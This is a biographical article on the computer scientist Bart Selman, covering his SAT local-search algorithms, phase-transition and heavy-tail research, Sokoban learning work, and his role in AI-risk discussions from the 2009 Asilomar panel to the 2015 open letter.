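# Bart Selman: Cornell computer scientist, AI researcher and president of AAAI

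## Education and the Bell Laboratories years

Bart Selman is a Dutch-American computer scientist at Cornell University. Underline's speaker biography, *Bart Selman*, gives his title as Joseph C. Ford Professor of Engineering and Computer Science. He became known in the 1990s for programs that solve hard logical problems by starting from a guess and repairing it. From 2020 to 2022 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society of AI researchers, which was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007. He has also worked on AI alignment (he usually says "value alignment"), the problem of making AI systems pursue their objectives in ways that respect human values.

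Selman received a master's degree in physics from the Technical University of Delft in 1983 (the Chessprogramming wiki's *Bart Selman* lists it as a bachelor's). He then studied computer science at the University of Toronto, where he received a master's in 1985 and a PhD in 1991. His supervisor was Hector Levesque, who worked on knowledge representation, the study of how a program can hold facts in a logical language and draw conclusions from them. In the 1980s Levesque and Ronald Brachman wrote a series of papers on a trade-off in that field: the more a language can express, the longer a program may need to reason in it. Selman's thesis, *Tractable Default Reasoning*, concerns one kind of reasoning where this trade-off is severe. "Tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

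### Defaults, and why they are slow

A default is a rule of thumb that allows exceptions, such as "birds fly", which is false of penguins. People use such rules all the time because they rarely have all the facts. Levesque hoped that defaults would also reduce the computation a program needed. The program could fill gaps in its facts with typical values and then look up answers as in a database, instead of considering every possibility the gaps left open. But the formal theories of defaults available in the 1980s were, if anything, harder to compute with than ordinary deduction.

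In *Model-Preference Default Theories*, Selman and Kautz (1990) looked for forms of default reasoning that a computer could handle. Henry Kautz, who had taken his own master's at Toronto, was by then at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In their system, a default ranks complete descriptions of the world. For example, if two descriptions both include a certain student and differ only in whether that student is an adult, the rule "students are typically adults" ranks the one with the adult higher. Default reasoning means finding a description that no other description strictly outranks.

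One of their examples shows the need for exceptions. In it, students are typically adults, adults typically have jobs, and students typically do not. The rules about jobs conflict, so the employed student and the unemployed student both rank highest. Letting a more specific rule override a more general one resolves the conflict. A rule that adult students typically have no job then blocks the rule about adults in general, leaving only the unemployed adult student.

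With k yes-or-no facts there are 2^k complete pictures, more than a million billion for k = 50, so a program cannot check them all. Selman and Kautz showed that finding a top-ranked picture is NP-hard, which means that no fast method works in every case unless a great many other problems also have one. Their proof, which they credit to Borgida, turns a logical formula into defaults. A condition such as "x or y or z" becomes three rules: if x and y are false, prefer z true, and likewise for the other two pairs. When the formula has a solution, the top-ranked pictures are exactly its solutions. A method that always found a top-ranked picture quickly could therefore be used to solve logical formulas quickly, and nobody knows how to do that in every case.

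Selman and Kautz could find a top-ranked picture quickly by restricting the rules. When the "if" part of every rule mentions only things that are true (logicians call these Horn rules) and no rule overrides another, the search takes time proportional to n times k, where n is the total length of the rules. They were surprised that allowing overrides again makes the problem NP-hard. This happens because exceptions can express negation. One can invent a fact p′ that holds by default but fails whenever p holds, and then use p′ in place of "not p".

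Forbidding loops, so that no fact depends on itself through a chain of rules, makes it possible to allow exceptions and still compute quickly. Under that condition, their algorithm runs in time proportional to k times n². The condition holds for the category hierarchies people usually have in mind when they talk about defaults, such as penguins under birds and birds under animals. It rules out some natural sets of rules, though. For instance, adding a rule about whether adults are typically students to the example above creates a loop.

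Selman and Levesque (1990) also linked default reasoning to the search for explanations, as when a doctor reasons back from symptoms to a disease. In *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, they showed that a single core subtask accounts for the difficulty of both.

### SAT and local search

Selman still listed a Toronto address in the 1990 paper on defaults. By 1993 he and Kautz were in the AI Principles Research Department of AT&T Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey, and Cornell's computer science department included him in its annual report for 1997. In his student work, his strategy had been to weaken the language until even the worst case was fast. During these years he dropped that strategy and asked how often the worst case occurs.

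The test problem was satisfiability, or SAT, the task of finding true/false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or showing that none exist. The formula is usually a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of variables or their negations joined by "or". SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This also makes SAT useful, because engineers can translate chip verification, scheduling or the generation of hardware tests into it and run one general program on the result. *Satisfiability Solvers* (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, 2008), a handbook chapter that Selman co-wrote, reported that solvers by then could often handle structured problems with over a million variables.

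Around 1990 the standard approach was systematic. The Davis-Putnam procedure, which dates from the early 1960s, sets one variable at a time, simplifies what remains, and backs up to try the other value when it hits a contradiction. Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, proposed something much cruder, a procedure named GSAT. It uses local search, which means that it holds a complete guess at all times and changes one small part of it at each step:

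1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If all clauses hold, stop and report the solution.
3. Otherwise work out, for each variable, how many clauses would fail after flipping it from true to false or back. Flip the variable that leaves the fewest failures, even if the number does not go down.
4. After a fixed number of flips, start again from a new random guess. Give up after a fixed number of restarts.

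On the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C), GSAT might start with A true, B true and C false. Only (not A or C) fails. Flipping C satisfies that clause but makes (not B or not C) fail, and flipping B leaves (not A or C) failing. Flipping A satisfies (not A or C) without making another clause fail, since B keeps (A or B) true. GSAT therefore flips A, which solves the formula.

Few researchers expected local search to work on large SAT formulas. It had done well on the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but most thought this was because the puzzle was easy. On SAT, they expected the program to get stuck with a few unsatisfied clauses and no single variable flip that helped.

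Selman and Kautz (1993) examined how GSAT searches in *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing*. On a random formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the number of failing clauses dropped steeply during roughly the first 5% of the search. Nearly all the remaining time went on long plateaus, where many flips left the count unchanged before one lowered it. GSAT solved this formula in fewer than 500 flips. Simulated annealing, an older method that accepts some bad moves at random and allows fewer of them over time, still had five failing clauses at that point. The plateaus explain why it matters so much that GSAT accepts flips that leave the count unchanged. A program that stops when it can no longer improve will end up with a near-solution, which is usually useless in logic.

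The same experiments revealed a weakness in GSAT. Ginsberg and Jónsson supplied map-colouring problems (colour the points of a network so that no linked pair matches) with a lopsided structure, and basic GSAT failed on them every time. Almost every try ended with the same few clauses unsatisfied, because the many satisfied clauses outweighed them. Selman and Kautz gave each clause a weight and raised it by one whenever a try ended with that clause unsatisfied. On one such problem, this took GSAT from no solutions in 1,000 tries to 80.

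WalkSAT, which Selman developed with Kautz and Bram Cohen, adds randomness to reduce the risk of getting stuck. At each step it picks a failing clause at random and considers flipping only the variables in that clause. For each variable, it computes the break-count, the number of true clauses that the flip would make false. If a variable has a break-count of zero, WalkSAT flips it. Otherwise, it flips a random variable from the clause with probability p, and the one with the lowest break-count the rest of the time. The user sets p, known as the noise. Like GSAT, WalkSAT restarts after a fixed number of flips.

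In the example above, the only unsatisfied clause is (not A or C), so WalkSAT doesn't consider flipping B. Flipping C would break one clause and flipping A would break none, so it flips A at once.

WalkSAT picks each variable to flip from a clause that the current guess leaves false. Any solution makes that clause true, so it must give at least one of the clause's variables a different value, and flipping that variable brings the guess one step closer to the solution. A path of such flips therefore leads from any starting guess to a solution. The right variable isn't known, but with three variables per clause, a random pick has at least a one-in-three chance of being right. The idea came from a randomized algorithm that Christos Papadimitriou had devised for formulas with two variables per clause. *Noise Strategies for Improving Local Search* (Selman et al., 1994) compared this mixture of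 greedy and random moves with simulated annealing and with plain random noise, and found the mixture superior. It also applied the mixture to circuit design and diagnosis.

### Where the hard formulas are

Showing that a method can handle hard problems requires a supply of them, and random formulas had a mixed reputation because many turn out to be trivial. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), Mitchell, Selman and Levesque worked out how to generate hard ones. They fixed the length of the clauses, typically at three, and built each three-variable clause by drawing different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. They then varied only the ratio of clauses to variables and counted the steps that a Davis-Putnam program needed.

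Formulas with few clauses per variable are easy because almost any sensible series of choices leads to a solution, and those with many are easy because contradictions show up early and the program can soon stop. The effort peaks in between, at about 4.26 clauses per variable. The 430-clause formula in the plateau experiment, with a ratio of 4.3, is close to this peak. Near the same ratio, random formulas switch from almost always solvable to almost never solvable, and the switch becomes sharper as the number of variables grows. Researchers call it a phase transition because it resembles water abruptly freezing.

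A short calculation shows why random formulas should switch from solvable to unsolvable as clauses are added. A given assignment makes a random three-variable clause false one time in eight, so with n variables and m clauses, the expected number of solutions is 2^n × (7/8)^m. This shrinks towards zero as n grows if m/n exceeds about 5.19. The actual switch comes at a lower ratio because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. When Gomes and colleagues reviewed the problem in 2008, researchers had proved only that the threshold lay between 3.52 and 4.596, and the figure of 4.26 rested on experiment.

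Selman's first degree was useful here. He and Scott Kirkpatrick, one of the inventors of simulated annealing, applied a technique from statistical physics called finite-size scaling. It stretches the horizontal axis by an amount that depends on n, so that the curves for formulas of different sizes fall on top of one another. Selman and Kirkpatrick found that the threshold behaves much like phase transitions in disordered materials.

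Hard random formulas allowed a meaningful comparison of the methods. Selman and Kautz reported in 1993 that the fastest systematic programs could solve such formulas with up to 350 variables in about an hour on a workstation of the time, but could not solve those with 450. GSAT with an added random walk solved hard formulas with 1,500 variables, roughly four times the systematic programs' limit, in under an hour. The difference in computation was far greater than fourfold, because the running time of the systematic programs grew exponentially with the number of variables.

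The comparison holds only for formulas that have a solution. When GSAT or WalkSAT stops without finding one, the result doesn't show whether the formula has no solution or the search was unlucky. A systematic search that finishes without finding a solution proves that none exists. Some uses require that proof. For example, an engineer who wants to know that a circuit cannot reach a faulty state within twenty steps needs to show that the formula describing such a failure has no solution. Local search therefore never replaced systematic methods, and the best systematic solvers of 2008 were still derived from Davis-Putnam. Their improvements included random restarts, which grew out of later work by Selman and others on erratic running times.

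### Planning as satisfiability

In the GSAT paper, Selman and colleagues had suggested that it might be useful to treat reasoning tasks as searches for an assignment rather than as theorem proving, the usual approach in AI. Selman and Kautz pursued this idea furthest in planning, starting with their 1992 paper *Planning as Satisfiability*. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Planning programs usually searched through sequences of actions directly or tried to prove that a suitable sequence existed.

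To turn planning into SAT, one first fixes the number of steps. Every fact then gets a separate variable for each moment, and every possible action gets one for each step. Suppose blocks X and Y stand on a table and the goal is to have X on Y after one step. Three variables are enough for a bare version: "X is on Y at the start", "X is on Y at the end" and "the arm moves X onto Y". The clauses lay down the following:

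- X is not on Y at the start.
- X is on Y at the end.
- If the arm moves X onto Y, then X is on Y at the end. As a clause: the arm does not move X onto Y, or X is on Y at the end.
- If X is on Y at the end, then either it was there at the start or the arm moved it there.

Only one assignment satisfies all of these, and in it the arm moves X onto Y. The plan consists of the action variables that are true in that assignment. The last rule in the list is easy to overlook, but without it X could appear on Y without being moved. Selman and Kautz saw such plans when GSAT stopped just short of a full solution, with blocks suddenly shifting position by what they called "magical" moves. A realistic encoding has many more clauses, such as those stating that the arm can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it and that two actions that interfere with each other cannot share a step.

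Fixing the number of steps also makes planning easier. Computer scientists believe that planning without a limit is harder than SAT, because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. With a modest limit, planning becomes an NP problem and fits into a formula of reasonable size. If the solver finds no plan with five steps, for example, the planner tries six.

Basic GSAT at first had trouble with formulas for stacking blocks, which have the same kind of regular structure as the lopsided colouring problems it had failed on. Adding clause weights made it as fast as Davis-Putnam, but no faster. Kautz and Selman returned to the subject in 1996 with *Pushing the Envelope*. By 2008, Gomes and colleagues wrote that for many search and reasoning tasks, translating the problem to SAT and running a modern solver often worked better than a search program built for the original problem. Because local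 search cannot prove that a formula has no solution, GSAT can find a six-step plan but cannot show that five steps would not have been enough.

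## Research, teaching and honours at Cornell

Selman was on Cornell's faculty by 1997, while Kautz stayed with AT&T. Underline's biography shows that he held the Ford professorship by the time he was AAAI's president-elect. His term as president began in 2020. His main collaborator at Cornell has been the computer scientist Carla Gomes. They returned to systematic solvers, which had been slower than local search on random formulas, and tried to explain why the solvers' running times were so erratic.

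### Heavy-tailed run times and restarts

A solver of the Davis-Putnam kind has to choose which variable to set next and which value to try first. It ranks the options by a rule of thumb, and several often tie. If the solver breaks ties at random, its run time can vary on the same problem. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) studied this variation in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*. Most runs ended quickly, but a few took so long that they dominated the average, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. Gomes and her co-authors believed they were the first to find it in a purely computational setting.

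In an ordinary bell curve, extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Heavy tails shrink much more slowly. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues modelled heavy-tailed run times with distributions in which the chance of a run lasting longer than x falls roughly as x^(−α). If α is 1 or less, the mean run time is infinite.

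Suppose α is 1, so the chance of a run lasting more than x seconds is 1/x (for x of at least 1). Half of all runs finish within two seconds, but one in a thousand takes more than a quarter of an hour and one in a million more than eleven days. Runs of one to two seconds add about 0.7 seconds to the mean. Runs of two to four seconds add the same amount, as does each further doubling, so the total grows without limit. The average of 10,000 runs will usually be higher than the average of 100. Real search spaces are finite, so a true average exists, but it can be far too large to measure.

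The remedy is to stop a run after a fixed time and start again with new random choices. With a cutoff of two seconds, each attempt in the example has a 50% chance of success, so the solver needs two attempts on average, which take less than four seconds in total.

Restarts help because a long run usually results from a few bad early choices, which a restart discards. A wrong value near the start can commit the solver to exploring an enormous set of possibilities that contains no solution. Chen, Gomes and Selman described this with simplified search trees in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search* (2001). If each additional mistake is half as likely but makes the search three times as long, the rare long runs add more to the average run time than the common short ones.

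Gomes, Fernàndez Camon and colleagues (2005) stressed that not every problem behaves like this. If a solver is equally likely to finish in any second, however long it has been running, a restart gains nothing. A cutoff can also be too short for any run to succeed. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman had shown in 1993 that a solver can do nearly as well as with the best cutoff, without knowing it, by using run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Longer runs also matter for proving that a formula has no solution, which takes a complete search.

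In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (1998), Gomes, Selman and Kautz reported that randomization and restarts made leading systematic solvers several orders of magnitude faster on hard real-world problems. By 2001, several of the best SAT solvers used restarts.

### Backdoors

Worst-case theory gave no reason to expect solvers to handle structured problems with a million variables. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity*, proposed that practical problems often contain a "backdoor", a small set of variables. Once these variables have the right values, a fast method can solve the rest of the problem without guessing.

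One such fast method is propagation. If all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the last one has to be true. With the clauses (not A or B), (not B or C) and (not C or D), setting A to true forces B to be true, which forces C, which forces D. A is therefore a backdoor on its own. A "strong" backdoor leaves an easy problem whatever values its variables take, so trying every combination of values can also prove that no solution exists.

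A formula with 1,000 variables has about 10^301 possible assignments. If it has a backdoor of ten variables, the solver tries at most 1,024 combinations of their values, with a quick calculation after each. In the practical problems that Williams and colleagues examined, the number of backdoor variables grew only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The solver still has to find the backdoor, and there are more than 10^23 ways to pick ten variables out of 1,000. Finding a smallest backdoor is intractable in general, so solvers rely on rules of thumb that tend to choose influential variables early. This helps explain heavy tails. A run that sets the backdoor variables correctly at the start finishes almost at once, while a run that gets one wrong may search for a very long time. Random three-variable formulas do not seem to have small backdoors, which may be why systematic solvers did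 so much worse on them than on problems from industry.

### Learning to solve Sokoban

In his later work, Selman combined search with deep learning. He, Gomes and Dieqiao Feng, also at Cornell, tested this approach on the puzzle Sokoban, in which the player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a goal square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning without a limit on the number of steps.

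DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Even a very weak player wins some games against an equally weak opponent, so the program always had results to learn from. A puzzle has no opponent, and if the solution takes 200 pushes, random play will never reach it, so the program gets no sign of which pushes were good.

Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020), in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a curriculum, a series of easier exercises made from the puzzle itself:

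1. Keep the walls, but choose only two of the boxes and two of the goal squares at random.
2. Search for a solution. A neural network estimates which pushes are promising and how many remain, and a tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before each push.
3. Train the network on what the search found.
4. Repeat with new selections, and add another box when the success rate stops improving. Continue until all the boxes are back.

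The program doesn't wait for a perfect success rate because some exercises have no solution. For instance, the random choice may put both boxes in one room and both goals in another.

The three researchers tried this method on six puzzles that leading Sokoban programs had failed to solve, and it solved four, taking between 9 and 24 hours for each. Sokolution, a specialised Sokoban solver, solved one of the six in an hour, and the general planner FF solved none. The new method used five graphics processors, so the hardware was not equal. However, on one puzzle with 16 boxes, the time FF and Sokolution needed grew exponentially with the number of boxes, while the new method's time grew much more slowly. The network became worse at exercises with few boxes as it learned to handle many.

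*A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2020) describes a program that chooses its own exercises. For each exercise, the program keeps a score h between 0 and 1 for how often it has recently succeeded. After an attempt, it calculates (result − h)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A first success on an exercise it had always failed gives 1, while another success on one with h = 0.9 gives only 0.01. The program practises more on exercises with high values, which are at the edge of its ability.

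Feng and colleagues tested the system on 225 puzzles that none of four specialised solvers had solved within ten minutes. They added one improvement at a time:

| System | Puzzles solved, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| Basic curriculum | 30 |
| + reward for exploring unfamiliar positions | 52 |
| + network suited to boards of different shapes | 72 |
| + automatic choice of exercises | 115 |
| + training on all 225 puzzles together | 146 |
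| + 3,137 easier puzzles, without their solutions | 179 |

Choosing exercises automatically made the largest difference, with 43 more puzzles solved. Unlike the other rows, the last two describe a single network that learned from many puzzles instead of a new network for each.

Both systems learned mainly from successes. In *Graph Value Iteration* (2022), Feng, Gomes and Selman found a way to learn from failed searches too. A failed search leaves a map of the positions it visited. The network estimates how far the positions at the edge of this map are from the goal, and the program works backwards from there. If a position leads to two others that seem to be 40 and 50 pushes from the goal, its own estimate becomes 41. On 180 hard puzzles, adding this information raised the number solved from 146 to as many as 175 without practice on easier puzzles, but training on failed searches alone solved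 none.

Heavy tails also appeared in Sokoban. In *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022), the three researchers trained a network on solutions from Sokolution and used it to guide a search. Of 137 puzzles that Sokolution could not solve in two hours, the guided search solved 69% within ten minutes, even though it examined only about a seventeenth as many positions per second as Sokolution. On some of the hardest puzzles, almost every run failed but an occasional one finished quickly, so restarts helped by giving the program more chances at a quick run.

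### Two claims about the Sokoban program

Selman described this work in *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He said traditional planners could manage about 100 pushes, while his group's program solved puzzles that needed 1,500 to 2,000 steps.

The papers support the first figure. Feng and colleagues took a puzzle with a 210-step solution and started the older programs closer and closer to the end. A leading general planner from 2018 needed three hours to solve it with 100 steps left and more than twelve with 110 left. Sokolution solved it with 150 steps left in four hours. They estimated Sokolution would need almost two years to solve the whole puzzle.

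The second figure is higher than any in the two 2020 papers, which report plans of "over two hundred actions" and "several hundreds of steps". One of them mentions 2,000, but as the length at which the program abandoned a plan. Selman may have been counting all the player's moves instead of only the pushes. Plans counted in moves are three to four times longer, so a plan of 500 pushes would have 1,500 to 2,000 moves. But he gave the older programs' limit in pushes, so if he was counting moves for the new program, his comparison overstates the improvement.

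A human player learns within a minute not to push a box into a corner. Selman's other claim was that the network had no general notion of a corner and avoided a particular one only if it had already encountered a box stuck there. His students doubted this, but when they ran experiments they observed the behaviour he had described.

Feng and colleagues had given a more favourable account in 2020, writing that their program could learn in training that corners are dead ends and that this knowledge generalised well across the puzzle. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the program trained on one puzzle at a time, with fixed walls, and so could learn about each corner separately and still avoid them all. Testing whether the knowledge generalised would require a corner that the network had never seen in use, and neither 2020 paper reports such a test.

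The published results give Selman's claim some indirect support. In the first paper, the network's estimates were less accurate when the boxes stood in random places that the search had rarely visited. The 2022 study of heavy tails tested whether a network ranked the correct move above moves that made the puzzle unsolvable. The network did so in 93% of positions from puzzles it had trained on, 81% from new puzzles and 68% from the hardest ones. This suggests a network can learn something general about dead ends but apply it unreliably. However, that network had learned from another program's solutions, so the result may not apply to the earlier system.

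### Crystal structures from X-ray data

Selman has also combined learning and reasoning in materials science. When X-rays pass through a crystal, its regularly spaced atoms scatter them into a pattern of peaks. Each crystal structure, or phase, has its own pattern. A new material often contains several phases whose peaks overlap, and researchers have to work out which phases are present and in what amounts. According to AIhub's *Bart Selman’s presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022), this typically took about a year, and "deep reasoning networks" reduced it to minutes.

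A standard neural network would need to learn from many patterns with known answers, which are scarce for new materials. A deep reasoning network instead generates a candidate mixture of phases, then checks how closely their combined pattern matches the measurement and whether the mixture obeys the rules of thermodynamics. For example, a material made of three elements can normally contain at most three phases in equilibrium at a given temperature and pressure. The network adjusts the mixture to reduce both kinds of error, so it can work directly on the measurements without labelled examples. However, it depends on prior knowledge of crystal phases and on the rules being right.

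### Honours

AAAI has twice given Selman its Classic Paper Award, which goes to the most influential work from a past conference. He shared the 2011 award with Levesque and Mitchell for their two 1992 papers, on GSAT and on hard random formulas, and the 2016 award with Gomes and Kautz for the 1998 paper on restarts. *Pushing the Envelope*, his planning paper with Kautz, received an honourable mention in 2014. The paper on hard formulas had also won a prize for the best written paper at the 1992 conference, where AAAI (1992) praised its clarity and the support for its claims. Underline lists six best paper awards in all, along with a Career award from the US National Science Foundation, a Sloan Research Fellowship and the first John McCarthy Research Award, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence give to mid-career researchers. Cornell has given Selman its Stephen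 Miles Excellence in Teaching Award and its Outstanding Educator Award. He is a fellow of AAAI, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

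## How he came to work on AI risk, 2008 to 2018

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, set up a panel to consider how AI might affect society in the long run, and he and Selman co-chaired it. The panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Six years later Selman was telling other researchers that progress had sped up dramatically and that they should agree on safeguards.

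### The 2009 Asilomar panel

Selman and Eric Horvitz chaired the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Manuela Veloso, Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, and to respond to fears of losing control of them. After several months of discussion by email and phone, most of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs published their interim report that August (Horvitz and Selman 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

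The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester's subgroup examined fears about control, including the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which can then design a still better one, and the improvement may keep accelerating. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a coming "singularity". The interim report records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

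Even so, the members wanted more research on understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do, much as engineers already used SAT solvers to verify circuits. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different forms were.

Milind Tambe's subgroup was asked to judge the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the interim report gives no dates. It describes work on shorter-term problems, such as protecting privacy, getting machines to explain their reasoning and passing control smoothly between machines and people. The subgroup also discussed malware that could learn about people over a long period, reason about them and then act in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks but recommended working on defences before any appeared.

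David Waltz's subgroup dealt with ethics and law. Its members asked who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage, and how people would respond to machines that appear to care about them but have no feelings.

The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman wanted their panel to show the same social responsibility and produce an equally clear report. They wrote that the similarities ended there, since the biologists had only recently learned to modify genes and met during a moratorium on the research. AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its researchers often found the pace disappointing. Some panel members thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

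The slow pace of progress is the closest thing to an argument for the panel's reassurance. A contributor to an online forum complained that they could find nothing to justify the panel's position. The complaint was fair, at least about the interim report. Horvitz and Selman wrote that scientists felt comfortable and that the panel should share the reasons, but they did not give those reasons.

They also wrote that the final report was still to come, but it seems never to have appeared. AAAI lists only the interim report and the slides from a July 2009 briefing. Horvitz continued the project in another form, through a century-long programme at Stanford that grew out of the panel. He described it in Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, where he repeated the panel's warning about malware. He also listed loss of control among the programme's topics and left open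 whether it could happen.

The interim report gives the panel's collective view, not the personal views of its two chairs. Selman's later remarks suggest that he saw no urgency either. Wallach, Gomes and colleagues name him in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* as one of the long-serving researchers who had begun to think computer vision and speech recognition might be unsolvable. In his 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Selman recalled that the panel generally thought it was almost too early to worry. AI was still an academic subject, he said, and talk of what would happen once it worked "was premature at the time".

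That supports only the panel's claim about timing. The panel had also called the radical outcomes unlikely, which is a separate claim because a danger can be both distant and probable. A distant danger may also need early research, as the panel accepted in the case of malware.

### What changed his mind

Selman explained the change at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk on 4 January, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The other speakers were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Selman and Horvitz sat on the organizing committee.

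In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the talk, Selman attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work. For decades, researchers had written programs that reasoned, searched and planned on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman had done the same in his own planning research. A formula about stacking blocks has to state which block is on which, and a robot of the 1990s could not reliably work that out from a camera image. By his account, even Stanley drove "blind" in 2005. Once machines could see and hear, researchers could apply decades of work on reasoning and planning to the real world. Selman expected combining these techniques to be "a game changer".

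Deep learning had also succeeded unexpectedly. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The ideas turned out to need several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman took this as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the view that machine intelligence depends above all on enough computing power. The surprise weakened the panel's reassurance, which had rested on the judgement of experts in a field that had not foreseen it.

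Selman also listed crowdsourced data and money. Machines need to learn how people conceptualise the world, and large numbers of people were now supplying the data to teach them, for example by labelling images. Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale, and companies such as IBM had put whole engineering teams on single systems.

He did not think success was certain. Machines still lacked common sense and a deep grasp of language. A person who reads "A large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, but programs at the time struggled with such sentences.

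These reasons all make human-level AI look closer, but none shows that such a system would improve itself at an accelerating pace. Despite their title, the slides contain no argument for that. Selman also described opinion in the field differently at different times. In his slides, he wrote that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, while Wallach and colleagues quote him as saying at the same conference that "a majority" now had some concern about superintelligence. He cited no survey in the slides.

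Selman then returned to the 1975 meeting and asked what AI researchers could do. The biologists' experiments had posed an immediate physical danger, so containing the work and banning certain experiments reduced the risk considerably. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technologies behind them would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars and automated trading needed autonomous systems.

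He considered built-in safeguards more promising, such as proving that a system would stay within certain limits or having a separate AI module watch it as it ran. He acknowledged that such proofs depend on a description of the environment. A proof that a car will always stop in time, for example, holds only if that description covers everything on the road.

### The open letter and the complexity grant

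Selman and Gomes helped write an open letter that the Future of Life Institute issued in early 2015, according to *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015). The signatories, nearly 10,000 by that August, called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. *AI Magazine* printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with Selman's name fourth. The letter cites the 2009 panel as an earlier effort of the same kind, and eight of the panel's 25 members appear among the earliest signatories, including Horvitz, Mitchell, Etzioni and Boden. The letter does not mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, so they could sign it without abandoning their earlier scepticism.

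Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023) lists Selman's share as a $24,950 grant for "Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity". He proposed to study whether AI would advance even faster after reaching human level, which is the central question about an intelligence explosion.

Complexity theory is relevant here because it describes how the work a problem requires grows with its size. If a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. A self-improving machine would gain little on such a task, but much more on one where the work grows slowly. Under the proposal, different categories of cognition would therefore be considered separately. Complexity theory mostly describes the worst case, though,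 and Selman's research on backdoors had shown that practical problems can be far easier.

By January 2017 the project had turned to whether people could understand machines that outperform them. Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017) suggested in *Scaling-up AI Systems* that people often could. A program that reasons about millions of variables may depend on a few dozen "backdoor" variables, which it could list to explain its answer. This works only for problems with a small set of such variables.

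Their test case was a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns sequences of +1s and −1s, and the running totals of every term, every second term, every third term, and so on. If all these totals must stay between −2 and +2, the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. In 2014 Konev and Lisitsa used a SAT solver to show that no sequence of 1,161 terms works. There are about 10^349 candidates, too many to check one by one, so the solver used shortcuts and produced a proof of several gigabytes. Selman and his co-authors conjectured that a version people could follow probably exists.

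Gomes and Selman were less hopeful in an essay from about 2018 in the volume by Wallach and colleagues. They argued that people will never fully understand how some advanced systems weigh many factors at once, and so will need other reasons to trust them. People can trust the Erdős proof, for example, because a short program can check every step without relying on the solver that produced it.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, systematically examined possible moves and replies many moves ahead, so it could rule out certain losses within that range. AlphaZero relies more on a neural network's judgement of each position and plays better on average. Gomes and Selman still considered it less trustworthy, because the network might badly misjudge some unusual positions, just as specially altered images can fool a vision system.

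### From Berkeley to the 2018 forecast

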